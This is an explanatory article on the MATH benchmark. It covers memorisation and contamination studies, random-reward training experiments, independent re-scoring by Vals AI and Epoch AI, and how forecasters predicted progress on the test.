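The last row shows the effect of memorisation on MetaMath, an older open model. Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. MetaMath solved 53 of the training problems in their original form but only 12 in the simple version. On the test problems, it solved 6 in their original form and 9 in the simple version. The reasoning models don't show this pattern. o1-mini solved two more problems in the simple version than in the original, and did about equally well on training and test problems.

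The drop of about 16 points on the hard version is more difficult to interpret because the hard problems require more advanced mathematics, so even a model with no memory of the originals would do worse on them. To separate the causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's wrong solutions and attributed eight (40%) to memorised methods. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they attributed five (25%) to memorised methods. The percentages are rough because the samples are small.

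In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people present in a fixed order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are now 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can sit in any of ten seats, and the other two can be arranged in two ways, so the answer is 20/720 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12. It was correct in 10 of 20 attempts.

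### Truncated problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for memorization more directly by giving models only the beginning of a problem and letting them continue. One prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which is about whether 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question.

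The researchers repeated this for all of MATH-500 and for newer tests. The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, but to only 2% of the incomplete LiveMathBench problems. This contrast is hard to explain without contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data. Alibaba had removed overlapping text before training, but such filters can miss copies. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorization in the later Qwen3 models.

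A model that knows a problem's text may still be able to solve the problem without relying on memory. Wu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5 also does well on recent tests that it could not complete from memory. Their result makes Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score an unreliable measure of skill, but we can't tell from it how many points to subtract for memorization.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned rewards at random. The model's MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with a 29.1-point rise when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards mostly did not help Llama or OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

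Shao, Li and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, to a detail of GRPO called clipping. Clipping limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. With a typical limit of 20%, it discourages a probability of 0.5 from falling below 0.4 or rising above 0.6. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. Since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping restricts only decreases for that token. Over many updates, the effects of random rewards therefore don't cancel out, and behaviors that are already common become more common. Qwen often reasoned in Python code without running it, and solutions that did so were more often correct. The share of such solutions rose from 65% to over 90%.

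Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours likely tokens but argue that in Qwen it strengthens memorised answers. They generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes, and trained the same model on them. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. The comparison is imperfect because long decimal calculations differ from contest problems in ways other than being new, and a model may have fewer useful habits for random rewards to strengthen in such calculations.

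Other replies question the size of the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several studies of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, set the starting score too low. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format sharply lowers the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent improvement comes from adapting to the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team that ran the original experiment, also supports this view, reporting that an irrelevant prompt, without training, raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt.

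The effect may not require contamination. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are and gives the model no information about correctness. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of problems. The outcome depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. On this account, random rewards can make an existing ability easier to use, even when the training prompts contain no real problem to remember.

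*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping limits. It also reports that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, an exam written after Qwen2.5-Math came out. Whatever the cause, a 20-point rise on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a training method has taught a Qwen model any mathematics.

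### New exams

The simplest way to check whether a model is relying on memory is to test it on a new competition, because it cannot have trained on problems that did not yet exist. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, a few days before that year's AIME. It scored 87.3% on the 2024 exams and 86.5% on the 2025 exams, a difference of less than one problem in 30. If the model had relied mainly on memory of old contest problems, its score should have fallen further.

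Smaller open models have done worse on this check. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that models with extra reinforcement learning dropped significantly on AIME 2025, which resembles over-fitting to older tests. A harder exam is unlikely to explain a large drop, because o3-mini scored nearly the same on both years' exams.

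## Who tracked and forecast the scores, and what did they find?

Developers chose their own prompts, numbers of samples and tools when they reported MATH scores, so several outside groups gave models the same test to compare them fairly. Forecasters in 2021 expected far too little progress on MATH, but those who made predictions after Google published Minerva in 2022 came much closer.

### Developers' scores and outside tests

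Vals AI gave every model the same prompt, with one solved example, and graded the answers with the program Lightman and colleagues released. The table compares its results with the MATH-500 scores the developers reported.

| Model | Developer's score | Vals AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.8% | 94.6% |
| o4-mini | 97.5% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 92.2% |
| o3-mini | 97.3% | 91.8% |
| o1 | 96.4% | 90.4% |
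| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 87.2% |

The reasoning models scored 3 to 6 points lower in Vals AI's test than in OpenAI's table, while the general model GPT-4.1 scored 5 points higher. This cut o3's lead over GPT-4.1 from 15.7 points to 7.4. Vals AI drew its own 500 problems, but for a model that solves about 95%, a different sample should rarely change the score by more than 3 points. The larger gaps probably also reflect differences in prompts, settings or marking.

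Vals AI also published sample solutions, which show some of the mistakes behind the scores. In one, a model had to find 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. It correctly rewrote this as 3 + cot²20° + cot²40° + cot²80° and calculated the last three terms as 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. It then wrote that these three add up to about 8 instead of 9, so it answered 11 instead of 12.

### Epoch AI's Level 5 tests

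Epoch AI (2024) opened a public hub for its own test results in November 2024, because the field often relied on developers' claims about their models. The hub started with two tests, MATH Level 5 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI chose Level 5 because the best models were not yet scoring near the maximum on it, and because running its 1,324 hard problems was cheaper than running all 5,000 in the MATH test set.

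Every model gets the same instructions, which are to solve the problem step by step and put the answer on a last line beginning "ANSWER:". An answer in any other form earns nothing. Epoch AI then marks the answers in three ways:

- Simple rules compare the two answers as text, allowing for different ways of typing the same fraction.
- Algebra software checks whether two expressions are equal, so that 5/2 matches 2.5.
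- A language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, judges whether the answers match.

Epoch AI normally uses the language model's grading in its charts. A language model can recognise equivalent answers that fixed rules miss, but it can also make mistakes.

| Model | Release | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 67% |
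| o1-preview | September 2024 | 68% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 93% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 95% |

The last two scores come from a slide by the investment firm BOND, which took them from Epoch AI's May 2025 data. In early 2025, Epoch AI named o3-mini the leading model on this test.

General models were also improving quickly before reasoning models arrived. The February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 36%, and the September version scored 67%, almost the same as o1-preview.

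Some models with the same score on the easier MATH-500 also scored differently on Level 5. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini both scored 97.3% on MATH-500, according to their developers, but o3-mini scored 2 points higher on Level 5, a difference of about 26 problems. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.8 points, so o3-mini's lead is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

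### Training compute and open models

Epoch AI also compared scores with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, with 72.7 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, this gives about 7.8 × 10^24 operations.

Epoch AI found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise of around 17 points on MATH Level 5. The trend was much noisier than the one for GPQA Diamond. For example, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used roughly 12 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2.5, but it scored 21% against DeepSeek-V2.5's 46%.

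Newer models tend to beat older ones trained with the same compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, scored 22%. Llama 3.1 70B came out three months later with about the same estimated compute and scored 39%. The trend would predict a 17-point gain like this from ten times the compute. Qwen2.5-72B, also with about the same compute, scored 58% in September 2024. Epoch AI sees such differences as a sign of better training methods. Contamination may also have raised Qwen's score, since smaller Qwen2.5 models could complete many MATH problems from memory.

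The 17-point figure therefore describes the models Epoch AI tested and is a poor guide to the effect of adding compute alone. It also leaves out many of the best models, including o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

Epoch AI compared open and closed models on MATH Level 5 and found that the best open model at the end of 2024, Microsoft's Phi-4, was 29 points behind o1. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the gap between the best open and closed models fell to 2 points. Part of the narrowing was inevitable, because o3-mini, at 95%, had little room to pull ahead.

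### What trackers did after saturation

In February 2025, Hugging Face fixed the marking on its leaderboard for open models, which included MATH Level 5. An employee posting as burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's retirement on 14 March. Vals AI kept its MATH test going longer, but has since archived the results and stopped testing new models because scores had saturated. In its final ranking, from January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with 96.4%, followed by Grok 4 with 96.2% and GPT-5 with 96.0%, two problems behind Gemini 3 Pro.

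Harder math contests did not last much longer as benchmarks. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, Artificial Analysis removed AIME 2025 from version 4.0 of its index. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the usual design for such tests, text-only tasks that are easy to mark and take human experts at most a few hours, is obsolete.

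Replacing each saturated test with a harder one makes long-term progress difficult to follow, because scores on different tests are not comparable. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by placing models and tests on a single scale. Suppose one model has taken MATH Level 5 and GPQA Diamond, and a newer one has taken GPQA Diamond and a harder mathematics test. Their GPQA Diamond scores link MATH Level 5 to the harder test. With enough such overlaps, researchers can estimate the capability of every model and the difficulty of every test together.

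The predicted score of a model on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. Far below that point scores stay near zero, and far above it they stay near 100%.

For a rough illustration, we set D = 1.8 and α = 6 for MATH Level 5. These values are not Epoch AI's estimates, but they roughly reproduce its measured scores for GPT-4 (21%), GPT-4o (48%) and o3-mini (95%). Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities in the table.

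| Model | Capability | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 46% |
| o3-mini | 2.29 | 95% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 98.6% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99.4% |

Capability rose by 0.17 units from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the MATH score rose by more than 20 points. Capability rose twice as much from o3-mini to GPT-5, but the MATH score rose by only about 4 points, so a reader who saw only the MATH scores would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

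Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The index still includes MATH Level 5 among its 59 tests, which helps to place older and weaker models. It can also separate the strongest models, which MATH no longer can. GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models when it came out in August 2025, and Epoch AI's results page for the model, *GPT-5*, now lists it as 71st of 242.

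The index reduces each model to one number, so a model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at everything else gets a low value. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for particular tests, which would make them look more capable than they are.

### The forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and one of the creators of MATH, commissioned a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted what the best published scores on MATH and three other tests would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had $5,000 in prizes. Forecasters gave a probability for every range of scores, and the payment rule rewarded them for reporting the probabilities they believed.

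The record was 6.9% when the forecasts were made. The combined forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and just over 50% for June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by how much progress the 2025 figure implied. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts were due to be checked. That score was far out in the upper tail of the 2022 forecast and roughly what the forecasters had expected for 2025.

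The date was a coincidence. If Google had published a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much better, and the error would have appeared only in the following year's results.

Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Minerva's score in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, meaning that the group had given only about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher.

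In July 2022, after Minerva, Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023. The best score eligible under the contest rules was 69.6%, which Lightman and colleagues obtained with majority voting. That score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had slightly overestimated progress. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting site, was similar on the same date. Hypermind's forecasters, who had an extra month, also did well on MATH this time, but they again badly underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

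Steinhardt's forecast was good, although some of his reasoning was wrong. He had listed several possible sources of improvement, including larger models, more mathematical training data and better chains of thought, and estimated that together they could easily add 14 points. The actual gain was 19. GPT-4 was a stronger starting model than Minerva's, as he had expected, but Lightman and colleagues trained it on much less specialised mathematical text than Google had used for Minerva. He had also forgotten that newer models would learn from more general text.

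The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included experts in subjects such as AI and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. They forecast the best MATH score for 2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave the outcome that occurred a probability of 9.3%, and domain experts gave it 21.4%.

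The superforecasters' first predictions were much lower than their final ones. In the first round, around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 score would exceed 55%, which was less than 5 points above Minerva's new score. The experts did not make this mistake, perhaps because more of them had heard about Minerva by then. By the final round, around October, the experts' median forecast was about 80%.

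The superforecasters underestimated AI progress on all four questions. They gave a 9.3% probability to the MATH result, low probabilities to the outcomes on two other AI tests, and only 2.3% to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. The MATH result alone would not prove them wrong, because events with a 9.3% probability sometimes happen. The four results together are stronger evidence, though they are not independent, since the same advances raised several of the scores.

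Across all 38 tournament questions with known answers, the experts' advantage disappeared, and superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so a general habit of expecting little change does not explain their forecasts about AI.

### Why the 2021 forecasts were too low

In 2021, the only published MATH scores available to forecasters came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and all were below 7%. Scores that low are weak evidence of how far away success is, because models with very different levels of capability can all score close to zero. Ho and colleagues describe a similar problem with the hardest new tests. They probably overestimate the difficulty of these tests because few models have done well on them.

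The forecasters had little data, so their forecasts should have covered a wider range of scores. They also had a precedent for a large jump. The best score on LAMBADA, a test in which models predict the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. The best score on MATH rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in about 16 months.

A second explanation, that Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast could be, accounts for little of the error on MATH, though the limit did affect some questions. Samotsvety used software without such a limit and still put a score of 50.3% in the upper part of its forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, who forecast in the Hypermind contest, had not reached the limit on the MATH question. He thought he would have given high scores more weight on a more flexible website, but that 50.3% would very probably still have been above his 95th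 percentile.

The most convincing explanation is that forecasters lacked data and did not foresee new methods. Minerva combined several of these methods, including chain of thought, which had looked unhelpful in 2021 because it lowered GPT-2's score. Extending the existing trend in model size, as the 10^35 estimate did, could not have shown how much the methods would raise scores when combined.

The forecasters were not unusually pessimistic for the time. When the Berkeley group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because its problems were far too hard for existing models. Steinhardt believes most machine learning researchers would have predicted even less progress than the Hypermind forecasters did, although nobody collected the researchers' predictions.

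Later forecasts of mathematics scores have sometimes been very accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, a much harder test than MATH, and an outcome of 40.7%. OpenAI's o3 had already raised scores on that test from 2% to 24%, which gave these forecasters clear evidence of fast progress that the forecasters of 2021 did not have. In the same survey, forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test, predicting 62% when the outcome was 82%.

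### Do scores with Python count?

Forecasters also needed to agree on whether scores achieved with code counted as records. In August 2023, a few weeks after the date for that year's forecasts, Zhou and colleagues reported 84.3% with GPT-4 Code Interpreter, almost 15 points above the best score without code, which was 69.6%.

Some readers of the forecasts thought the higher score should count, since the Metaculus question about MATH did not forbid code. A member of the team that built the benchmark replied that a comment on an earlier version of the question had ruled out code at the beginning of 2022. The team member also noted that neither the contests nor the team's comparison with students had allowed calculators.

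The team member argued mainly that using code changes what the test measures. AIME answers run only from 0 to 999, so a program can often try all the possibilities. The same is true of some other MATH problems. One is to count the whole numbers n > 1 for which 2^24 is a perfect nth power. A person must see that n has to divide 24, which leaves seven values, but a program can test each n from 2 to 24.

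This is a strong argument for separating scores with code from scores without it, especially when comparing models with the students, but a weaker one for ignoring scores with code. Zhou and colleagues' model still had to turn each problem into a program, and checking its answers with code barely helped on geometry, where a program can rarely try every possibility. Someone who wants to know which problems an AI system can solve in practice would include the tools it normally has. A forecasting question can either allow or exclude code if it states the rule clearly from the start, which the Metaculus question did not do.
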